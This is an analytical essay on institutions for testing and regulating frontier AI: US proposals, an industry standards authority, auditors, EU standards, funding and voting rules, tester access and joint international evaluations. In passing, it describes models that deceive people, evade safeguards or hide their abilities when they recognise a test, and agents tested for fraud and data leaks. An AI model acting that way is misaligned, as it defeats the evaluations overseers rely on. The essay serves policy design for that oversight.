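On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* under his own name. His plan relies less on paperwork than Google's white paper does. It calls for an American standards body that would test frontier models itself, working with federal agencies and the national laboratories on dangers to national security.

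The body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. The rules could apply to any such model, open or closed, wherever its developer was based. Its tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other serious risks, including signs that a model was deceiving people or trying to bypass its safeguards. Developers would help write the tests at first, but the body would eventually write its own and keep the questions secret so nobody could train a model to pass them. It would update the tests perhaps every three months. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

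Developers would at first submit models for review voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". Because 30 days is the maximum, a company that submitted its model the day before launch would still have taken part. Once the test had been "shown to be effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass it before release in the United States.

Hassabis does not say who would decide when that point has come. The body's board could decide, but the companies would provide most of its money, and a company that expected to fail could keep asking for more research. The government could decide instead, but a private body cannot block a release until a law gives it that power. If Congress waits until the voluntary stage is over to write that law, supporters will have to win a second political argument, perhaps after public concern has faded.

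Congress could avoid this by passing the law at the start and delaying its binding part until the test meets published conditions.

### A trigger that outsiders could check

The law could instruct the agency that supervises the body to make the test compulsory when all of these conditions hold:

- Government testers secretly prepare 29 dangerous models and 29 harmless ones, and the body's test sorts all 58 correctly.
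- A second laboratory repeats ten of the body's reviews without seeing the results, and reaches the same verdict on at least nine.
- The body has completed each of its last ten reviews within 30 days.
- No developer has seen the test questions.

The testers need 29 dangerous models because a test that catches only 90% of them would catch 29 in a row less than 5% of the time (0.9<sup>29</sup> ≈ 0.047). A perfect score is therefore good evidence that the test catches more than 90%. If the body could miss one dangerous model and still succeed, the testers would need to prepare 46 for the same confidence. Testing the harmless models checks the rate of false alarms in the same way.

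The testers could make a dangerous model by taking an existing one, removing its safeguards and training it to attack practice networks. They could train others to hide their abilities whenever they recognised a test. These models would have to stay on isolated computers. Training 29 separate frontier models would cost far too much, so many would be variants of the same few. Because variants tend to resemble one another, a perfect score would be weaker evidence than calculated.

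If the body failed, it could try again with an improved test and new models. The agency would publish every attempt, because a poor test may eventually pass by luck if it gets enough chances. The law could also set a deadline, perhaps two years after the body opens, for the agency to either make the test compulsory or tell Congress which condition remains unmet, so that companies could not delay the binding stage without the public knowing.

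A test that met the conditions in January might have changed by April, so the body would need to repeat the trial, perhaps once a year. Even a perfect score would show only that the test finds dangers the government's testers know how to create.

### The White House version

Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it, and the SEC would oversee the new body, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. But Congress has given the energy regulator much the same role over NERC, so the SEC is not the only possible choice. The SEC has experience supervising private regulators but no particular expertise in testing AI.

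The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all favoured a body that could certify developers and limit access to dangerous models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But the federal version stalled when a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

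### An industry body without a government

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already begun discussing a body of their own. They had held several working-group meetings since July, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026), and Sam Altman said the leading laboratories had to create such a body even without government support. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the work was under way.

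Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027. The more detailed reports describe only a plan, though one news aggregator has described the body as formally launched. As of early December, the companies do not appear to have announced an opening, a chief executive or a set of rules, so the Authority is best treated as unfinished.

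The companies had approached at least two people about the chief executive's job, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, which relayed The Information's reporting. They included Sriram Krishnan, who had ruled out formal licensing as he left the White House in July, and Arati Prabhakar, a former director of the White House science office. The companies had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself or only write standards.

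People involved in the plan thought CAISI might lack the money and technical capacity to test the most advanced models. The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A well-funded industry body could do work the government is neglecting.

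The reports Stan summarises say the Authority would write standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The reports do not explain how it would enforce any of this. It could expel a member or withdraw a certificate, but the company could keep selling its models. A developer that expected trouble could also decline to join.

Competitors who set standards together without government supervision may also break antitrust law, which forbids companies from agreeing to restrict competition. In 1980 the American association that writes the electrical code was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting, where the proposal lost by four votes. A plastic-pipe maker sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the steel companies could be liable for packing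 the meeting. Large AI developers could similarly write a standard that open models would fail.

Much safety work would still be lawful. In 2014, American antitrust officials advised that companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls this a useful precedent, but cautions that it does not settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. By this reasoning, the Authority could circulate a warning about a new jailbreak with little legal risk, but an agreement to delay every new model by three months would need legal advice and perhaps a new law.

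The companies may not get that law. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". The Justice Department's antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, was more welcoming and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Like Ferguson, AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* warns that regulation could favor established companies. If Congress later copies the White House Accord into law, the companies that signed it will have written their own rules and complied in advance, while smaller developers will have to build the same internal controls from nothing. This is a good reason to give outsiders a vote on any industry standard before a government adopts it.

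### Independent verifiers

Congress could also require companies to hire independent verifiers, as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July. Its original cosponsors included Scott Franklin, also a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat.

The bill covers developers that invest heavily in AI research, and its requirements vary with their size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Developers would have to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks and report safety incidents. "Independent verification organizations" would then review the developers. The sponsors' summary lists no requirement that a verifier approve a model before its release.

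OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for independent audits. CBS News reported in September that the company had never backed a federal requirement for third-party review (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*) before this one. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

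The states' powers are more contentious. Trahan's office said the original bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. After the November elections, Trahan began rewriting it to override only state laws less strict than the federal one, according to Politico reporting cited by Lau and colleagues. For example, if the federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. The new version would also extend incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

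Obernolte has not agreed to these changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. He had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December on a package that included the bill, but at the start of December the sponsors were still reworking it. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January, so supporters will probably have to introduce a new one.

They will also face competing proposals. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, have published an outline for another AI bill. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill would have the NSA, rather than private verifiers, review models.

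California's SB 813, as state senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would reward developers for having private organisations certify their AI models. A developer sued over an injury or damaged property could use the certificate as a defence. The state's attorney general would license the certifying organisations and could revoke the licence of any that did its job badly.

This would make a voluntary certificate valuable without forcing anyone to get one, but it would move the cost of a verifier's mistake onto the injured person. If a certified model causes a factory fire because the verifier skipped a test, the factory's owner may be unable to recover the loss from the developer. A safer version would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, but let the owner overturn that presumption by showing what the verifier had missed.

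Verifiers can also approve a company without looking at what it makes. TÜV Rheinland, a private German company, certified the quality system of the French breast-implant maker PIP. PIP was filling implants with cheap industrial silicone, but it knew in advance when the verifier would visit and prepared for it. French regulators discovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that the verifier had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants.

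Google's plan could fail in the same way, because its auditors would work from predefined sets of company documents. A licence for an AI verifier should require the verifier to choose some of the records it reads and to run at least a few tests on the actual model.

### Stock exchange rules

On 1 December the Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small American exchange, announced that it had filed proposed AI safety standards with the SEC. The standards would require an annual independent examination and public reports on companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026).

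Under American law a stock exchange is a self-regulatory organisation, so the SEC handles its rules much as it handles FINRA's. If the SEC approves a listing rule, every company the rule covers must follow it or risk removal from the exchange. Removal makes a company's shares harder to sell and can raise its borrowing costs.

A company can avoid one exchange's AI examination rule by listing on another exchange. Congress prevented this kind of avoidance for audit committees in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, when it ordered all American exchanges to require that listed companies have independent ones. One small exchange can show that AI examinations are practical, but Congress or the SEC would have to extend the rule to the larger exchanges for it to affect most listed companies, and private companies would still be exempt.

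Courts may also object to an exchange's rule on AI. In 2021 the SEC approved a Nasdaq rule that asked companies to appoint diverse directors or explain why they had not. A federal appeals court struck it down in December 2024 because it was too loosely connected to the purposes of securities law. An exchange could defend an AI rule more easily by showing that a serious accident would cost shareholders money. That argument covers a break-in that leads to lawsuits, but it is weaker for harms that fall mainly on people outside the company.

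### Standards with legal effect in Europe

The EU regularly uses voluntary standards to fill in the details of binding laws. The law sets a general duty, and the European Commission asks the European standards organisations, mainly CEN and CENELEC, to describe how a company can meet it. If the Commission accepts their text, it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal, and the text becomes a "harmonised standard".

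If a company follows the harmonised standard, regulators must presume that it meets the legal duties the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. A company may use another method, but it then has to prove compliance itself. Few companies choose to do this, so the standard becomes nearly compulsory in practice.

In May 2023, the European Commission asked standards organisations to write standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, by April 2025. They missed the deadline. The legal duties were set to begin in August 2026, and companies complained that they would have to comply without knowing what regulators would accept.

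The EU therefore delayed the law. Most duties for high-risk AI will now begin in December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices will begin in August 2028 instead of August 2027, The National Law Review reported. Job applicants will wait 16 months longer for the law's protections. Companies that waited for the standards lost nothing and avoided the early spending of those that prepared for the original date.

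Under the AI Act, the Commission can write "common specifications" with the same legal effect as a standard if the standards organisations refuse a request, miss its deadline or deliver an inadequate text. The founders of an international body could include a similar power, although governments will use it only if they have enough experts to write a better text.

For frontier models, the EU used a faster method. Independent experts wrote a code of practice, with input from about 1,000 participants. They finished it in July 2025, ten weeks late but three weeks before the duties on these models began. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

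A company that signs the code can cite it as evidence that it has met its duties. The Commission may still decide otherwise, because signing does not give the company the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. A company that has not signed must show compliance by other means and can expect more questions from the Commission.

The code makes some of the AI Act's vague duties easier to check. Where the Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay", the code gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights. Officials can revise these deadlines without asking the European Parliament to rewrite the Act.

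Australia plans to put standards into law more directly. On 10 November its government announced that it would make its AI Standards compulsory for every frontier company operating in the country, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). A new regulator would enforce them, with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation and keep up with changes to the standards. The government has not yet published a draft law, a starting date or a definition of the companies covered.

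Governments that rely on outside standards must decide how to handle changes to them. A law that refers to one dated edition may soon require an obsolete test, while a law that refers to the latest edition lets private experts change people's legal duties without a vote in parliament. An international body could publish revisions on a fixed schedule and give each government 60 days to reject one before it took effect there. NERC is a partial precedent, because its standards also apply in much of Canada, where provincial authorities make them binding under their own laws.

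Binding standards should also be free to read. Standards organisations often earn money by selling their documents, but the EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that the public must have free access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. An AI body that expects governments to adopt its standards should not depend on selling them.

### Who writes, who checks and who punishes

| Design | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who punishes | Typical failure |
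|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | FINRA, with SEC approval | FINRA's examiners | FINRA, with appeals to the SEC and courts | Missing a danger outside its legal remit |
| Google's FARO | Each company at first, later the FARO | Independent auditors | The FARO, under a federal department | A company passes an audit of its own weak rules |
| Hassabis's body | The body, at first with developers' help | The body and government laboratories | Nobody at first; later, a failed test blocks US release | The voluntary stage never ends |
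| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | The Authority | Undecided | The Authority, at most by expulsion or loss of a certificate | Careless developers stay out |
| Independent verifiers | Lawmakers set duties; companies or verifiers supply the details | Private verifiers | Public authorities or courts | Verifiers inspect paperwork and miss the product |
| Stock exchange rule | The exchange, with SEC approval | An independent examiner | The exchange, by removing the company's shares | Companies list elsewhere |
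| EU harmonised standard | European standards organisations | The maker or an outside assessor | Public authorities | The standard is late, and the law waits for it |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts | The European Commission | The European Commission | A leading developer refuses to sign |

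## Money, votes, access to models and secrecy

Any of these designs can fail if the body runs short of money, cannot agree on a standard or never sees the models it should test. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations published an article on how to design an American AI regulator. Its authors, who include a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and a former AI adviser at NIST, raise five questions that an international body would also face.

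| Question | What could go wrong | What the article proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Companies pay for the body, and its board comes to share their priorities | Keep industry money away from whoever defines "safe" |
| National security | Findings leak, or the body turns into a branch of the intelligence services | Agree on levels of secrecy before the first dangerous finding |
| Legitimacy | Allies and the public do not trust the results | Reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups |
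| Access and talent | Companies choose what testers see, and employ most of the people able to test | Tie company funding to access for several years; make testing a career |
| Measurement | A certificate describes a model that has since changed | Certify the developer's processes and keep monitoring |

The article also proposes dividing the work among separate organisations. One would take no industry money and would write the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies would pay for the shared testing software, perhaps through MLCommons. Institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations. The article suggests pairing RAND, which does classified research, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group.

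This division protects the definition of safety better than it protects the test results. Three of the AI institutes tested the same model and found that testing software can change its score by several points. The people who write the specifications should therefore approve the software that companies pay for. The article also leaves open who would pay the evaluators, although a conflict of interest would do the most harm there.

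### Who pays the testers

The article compares company-funded testing with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A credit rating is an estimate of how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for ratings, but from the 1970s the agencies charged the sellers of bonds instead. A bank that had packaged thousands of home loans into bonds could ask several agencies what rating to expect and hire the most generous, so a stricter agency lost the fee.

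According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006, and 83% of those securities were later downgraded. The fees were one cause, and another was that the agencies had badly underestimated how far house prices could fall.

Under the White House Accord, each AI company likewise chooses and pays its own auditor. A technology auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible audit market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Careful auditors would profit from such a market, but the history of credit ratings supports the argument.

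An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there hired the auditors who measured their pollution. In the experiment, which Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013, some factories instead received an auditor at random, a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most, but an AI body could copy all of them.

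A central fund paid for by governments would not depend on the companies for money, and a government can increase its funding quickly. Canada, for example, is spending $50 million to expand its AI Safety Institute, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*. But a government can also cut the budget of a body whose findings it dislikes.

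Fees from member states spread that risk, but unevenly if one country pays much more than the rest. In January 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the World Health Organization. The WHO lost its largest donor and cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth.

A third possibility is a levy on the industry. Suppose frontier developers have combined annual revenue of $40 billion and pay 0.05% of it:

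0.0005 × $40 billion = $20 million

That is more than CAISI's whole budget, which Sexton puts at $15 million. A rate of 0.25% would raise the $100 million a year he wants for CAISI. Either rate would be a negligible expense for the companies, and the fund would grow with the industry.

However, a body funded by a share of companies' revenue has a reason to want them to sell more. A company that earns $24 billion of the $40 billion would supply 60% of the money, and could threaten to leave if the scheme were voluntary. A developer that gives its models away might pay almost nothing, though its models cost as much to test as anyone else's. The law should therefore make the levy compulsory, and the body should keep a reserve worth at least a year's spending. Founders who share the concern about industry money raised in the article could spend the levy on tests and use state budgets to pay the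 people who write the standards.

Underfunding also weakens legal powers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan that would make CAISI tests compulsory but let a developer release its model if CAISI misses the deadline. The requirement would therefore bind companies only to the extent that CAISI can test their models on time.

### Who can block a standard

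In July the president of the UN General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, said that agreement among the UN's 193 members was "almost impossible", Stokel-Walker reported. A body's voting rule determines how much agreement it needs. Under consensus, a standard passes if no member objects. Under a qualified majority, it passes with a set share of votes larger than half, such as two-thirds. Weighted voting gives some members more votes than others.

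Suppose ten states vote on a standard that would require developers to test whether each frontier model can attack computer networks. State A hosts 60% of frontier development, B hosts 25%, C 10% and D 5%. The other six host none. B and two of those six vote against the standard, and the remaining seven vote for it.

| Rule | Result | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Fails | Any one state |
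| Simple majority | Passes | Any five states |
| Two-thirds of states | Passes, with no vote to spare | Any four states |
| Votes weighted by share of development, 70% needed | Passes with 75% | A alone, or B and C together |
| The same weights, 85% needed | Fails | A alone, or B alone |
| Two-thirds of states, including three of the four hosts | Passes | Any four states, or any two hosts |

Weighting votes by AI development gives A a permanent veto and gives the six states without developers no influence. The United States has a similar veto at the International Monetary Fund, where the most important decisions need 85% of the votes and it holds about 16.5%.

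Giving every state one equal vote creates the opposite problem. A standard that only A opposed would pass by nine votes to one, but A could refuse to apply it to 60% of the world's frontier development. The last rule in the table is probably the best for technical standards, because neither the hosts nor the other states can pass a standard alone, and no single state can block one. A country in A's position may still refuse to join unless it can decline to apply a standard, as ICAO members can.

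Founders must also decide whether anyone besides governments gets a vote. At the International Labour Organization, each country sends four delegates, two from government, one from employers and one from workers, and each delegate votes separately. A new labour convention needs two-thirds of the votes, so the employers, with a quarter, cannot block one alone. This system is harder to copy for AI, because a handful of companies build the frontier models and no organisation represents the public as trade unions represent workers. It would be safer to give companies seats on the committees that draft standards, where their knowledge is most useful, but no vote on adopting them.

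Public interest groups are easy to leave out. The UN's new AI for Good Global Commission has more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE, but Stokel-Walker reports that it has no one from civil society or universities. FINRA's board has a public majority, but such a majority may not stay independent. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns of "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest. Barring board members from working for a developer for two years after they leave would reduce this risk, but would also deter some well-qualified people.

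States without frontier developers mostly want to know whether the models their citizens use are safe. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, asks why Britain and the United States should have that assurance when 191 other countries do not. He proposes a small UN evaluation unit, built from existing UN resources, which companies would invite to test their models as they already invite the British and American institutes. The unit would be cheap to set up, but any company could decline to invite it. An allied body could offer similar assurance by including experts from states without frontier developers in its own testing teams.

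### A right to test, or an invitation

Today companies decide whether to give testers access, usually one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. Under this arrangement, CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Carvao in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*. But this access is unreliable. The Logic reported in 2024 that Britain's institute had struggled to get the access developers promised it the year before.

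A company that invites testers can choose a late date, give them a limited version of the model or offer only the models it plans to sell. A right to test should therefore also cover models that a company uses only internally. The law would have to say how early testers may start, what they may see and what happens to a company that refuses.

The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests that, until such a law exists, a company should promise both money and access, including access to its internal models, in one contract lasting several years. The company could then not quietly withdraw either, though its obligations would end with the contract.

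How much access testers get matters as much as when they get it. A tester who can only type questions and read answers has the same access as a customer. If the model refuses to write attack code, the tester cannot tell whether the model is unable to write it or its safeguards are working. Testers could find out by using a version without safeguards. If they were allowed to train the model a little further, they could also learn what someone who stole the weights could get it to do. Access to the model's internal calculations can help testers find out whether it is hiding an ability, and a description of the training data can show whether it included the test questions.

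Giving testers access to a model makes it easier to steal or copy, so the developer needs protection. The tester needs protection too, because if it sends secret questions to a model on the developer's computers, the developer can record them and train the next model to answer them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect the evaluator's secrets especially badly. The two sides could instead run the test on sealed computers that neither controls alone, and release only the results they agreed beforehand to share.

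The body also needs people who can use this access. If each tester costs $400,000 a year, a budget of $20 million pays for 50 people and leaves nothing for computing. AI companies can pay their best researchers far more than that. The article recommends scholarships that require years of public service in return, along with conflict-of-interest rules, so that fewer evaluators treat the job as a step towards working for a developer.

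### Sharing a dangerous finding

A body with early access to every leading developer's models would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies, as the article points out. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) suggests that before the British and American institutes share information with the rest of the network, they ask whether it belongs to a company and whether a leak could help someone build a more capable model or misuse an existing one.

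If the answer to both is no, the institutes should share the information by default, as with testing standards, evaluation software and definitions of an AI incident. They should decide case by case whether to share detailed testing methods, forecasts of future model capabilities, and test results for models already on sale. By default they should withhold pre-release test results, access to unreleased models and reports of break-ins at AI companies, though they might share some of these with one trusted ally.

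If institutes keep back early results, governments may have no time to prepare, because a developer may launch a model in dozens of countries on the same day. Thurnherr is cautious partly for fear that companies will stop cooperating if institutes share too much. That reason would be much weaker if testers had a legal right to access, but the danger of leaks would remain.

The body can reduce the cost by giving different people different parts of a finding. Canada's AI Safety Institute recommends separate levels of detail for the public, trusted institutions and developers in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* Suppose testers discover that an unreleased model can take over the control software of a common type of water plant by using a flaw nobody knew about:

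| Recipient | What the testers send | What they keep back |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | The prompts, the full record of the test and the flaw | Questions they will use on the next model |
| The maker of the control software | The flaw and how the model used it | The prompts |
| Allied governments | The type of plant at risk, the severity and how to protect it | The attack code and the prompts |
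| The public, after the repair | That the model failed a serious test, and how certain the testers are | Anything that would help someone repeat the attack |

An allied government could ask for more, and one of its experts could read the full record in the laboratory but not take a copy. Members should also promise not to share a finding without the permission of the institute that made it.

Some findings must reach someone who can act on them. Sexton notes that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would require a private verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the US commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then restrict the model, even during development. An international body would need a similar contact in each member government.

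Secrecy can also hide the testers' mistakes. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) criticises the classified benchmark under executive order 14409 because no outsider with the right expertise can catch errors in it. The proposal recommends that the Defense Department let government-funded research centres check the evaluation standards, since their staff could examine the test without making its contents public.

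### Accepting another country's result

If every country tests every model itself, developers have to repeat the same work for each country, and scarce testers duplicate one another's efforts. To rely on a foreign result, a country needs to know that its own laboratory would have found much the same. The network of AI institutes has run three joint exercises relevant to whether laboratories get similar results.

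In the first exercise, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the scores each institute recorded for the model, out of 100, on school mathematics problems and on a reading test that includes unanswerable questions.

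| Institute | Mathematics, at first | Mathematics, after correction | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

Singapore's mathematics score rose by more than six points after the institutes compared their code and records. They had set different limits on the length of answers, and their software picked out the final answer in different ways. The reading scores differed because the Americans gave the model more detailed instructions and asked it to reason step by step. If the test had measured a dangerous skill and the threshold for raising an alarm had been 80, only the Americans would have raised one.

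In February 2025, the institutes published the second exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, later that year, tested AI agents. One part tested in nine languages whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. Two AI models graded the agents' behaviour, but they disagreed with human graders about 23% and 28% of the time and were usually too lenient, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

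Countries could also dispute how the graders were told to score refusals. An agent failed if it refused a harmless task in which someone had hidden a malicious instruction (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). A regulator who cares only about preventing harm might count that refusal as a pass.

The other part measured agents' hacking skills. One model did worse as testers increased the randomness of its answers, while the other hardly changed. The agents also ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may understate what they can do. The exercise is better evidence of which settings matter than of whether separate laboratories would get the same results, because Singapore ran most of the fraud tests and the institutes divided up the variations on the hacking tests.

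The number of attempts can matter even more than such faults. If an agent has a 20% chance of breaking into a system on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89%. Two laboratories testing the same agent could therefore correctly report 20% and 89% if one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed ten.

Before countries accept one another's results, they would need to agree on at least:

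- the exact version of the model, and whether its safeguards are on
- the instructions, tools, number of attempts and computing power that the model gets
- how graders score the answers, and how many answers a human checks
- how many questions the test contains, and how to report uncertainty
- how a laboratory proves that it is competent

In July 2026 the institutes published a first guide that covers much of this, *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). It advises testers to record the model version, settings and scoring method, and to keep complete records of each run. It also advises them to adjust their instructions on one set of questions, roughly 70–80% of the total, and report results from the rest. But the guide leaves out agents, attempts to defeat safeguards and the interpretation of results, which matter most in deciding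 whether a frontier model is dangerous. The network plans to cover agents next, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (UK AISI, 2026).

Testers need a common rule for handling uncertainty because a single score can mislead. In the Canadian institute's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly could have a true success rate from 74% to 89%. If the pass mark were 80%, nobody could say whether the model had passed. Narrowing the range to about plus or minus two points would take roughly 1,350 questions.

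The body could check laboratories' competence by sending them all the same model once a year and comparing their scores. A laboratory whose result fell outside an agreed margin would lose recognition until it found the cause, much as Singapore's laboratory did in 2024.

Members could accept each other's test results and still make their own decisions. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has done this for chemicals since 1981. If a laboratory follows the OECD's test guidelines and rules for good laboratory practice, other members must accept its data, but each government decides whether to allow the chemical. An AI test result, however, should lapse when the developer retrains the model, weakens its safeguards or gives it powerful new tools.

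American participation would matter most, because most frontier developers are in the United States. The US institute helped lead the first exercise but is not among the nine participants listed for the third. It remains in the network, where NIST (2026) said in February that it intends to "advocate for U.S. interests" and for rigorous measurement.
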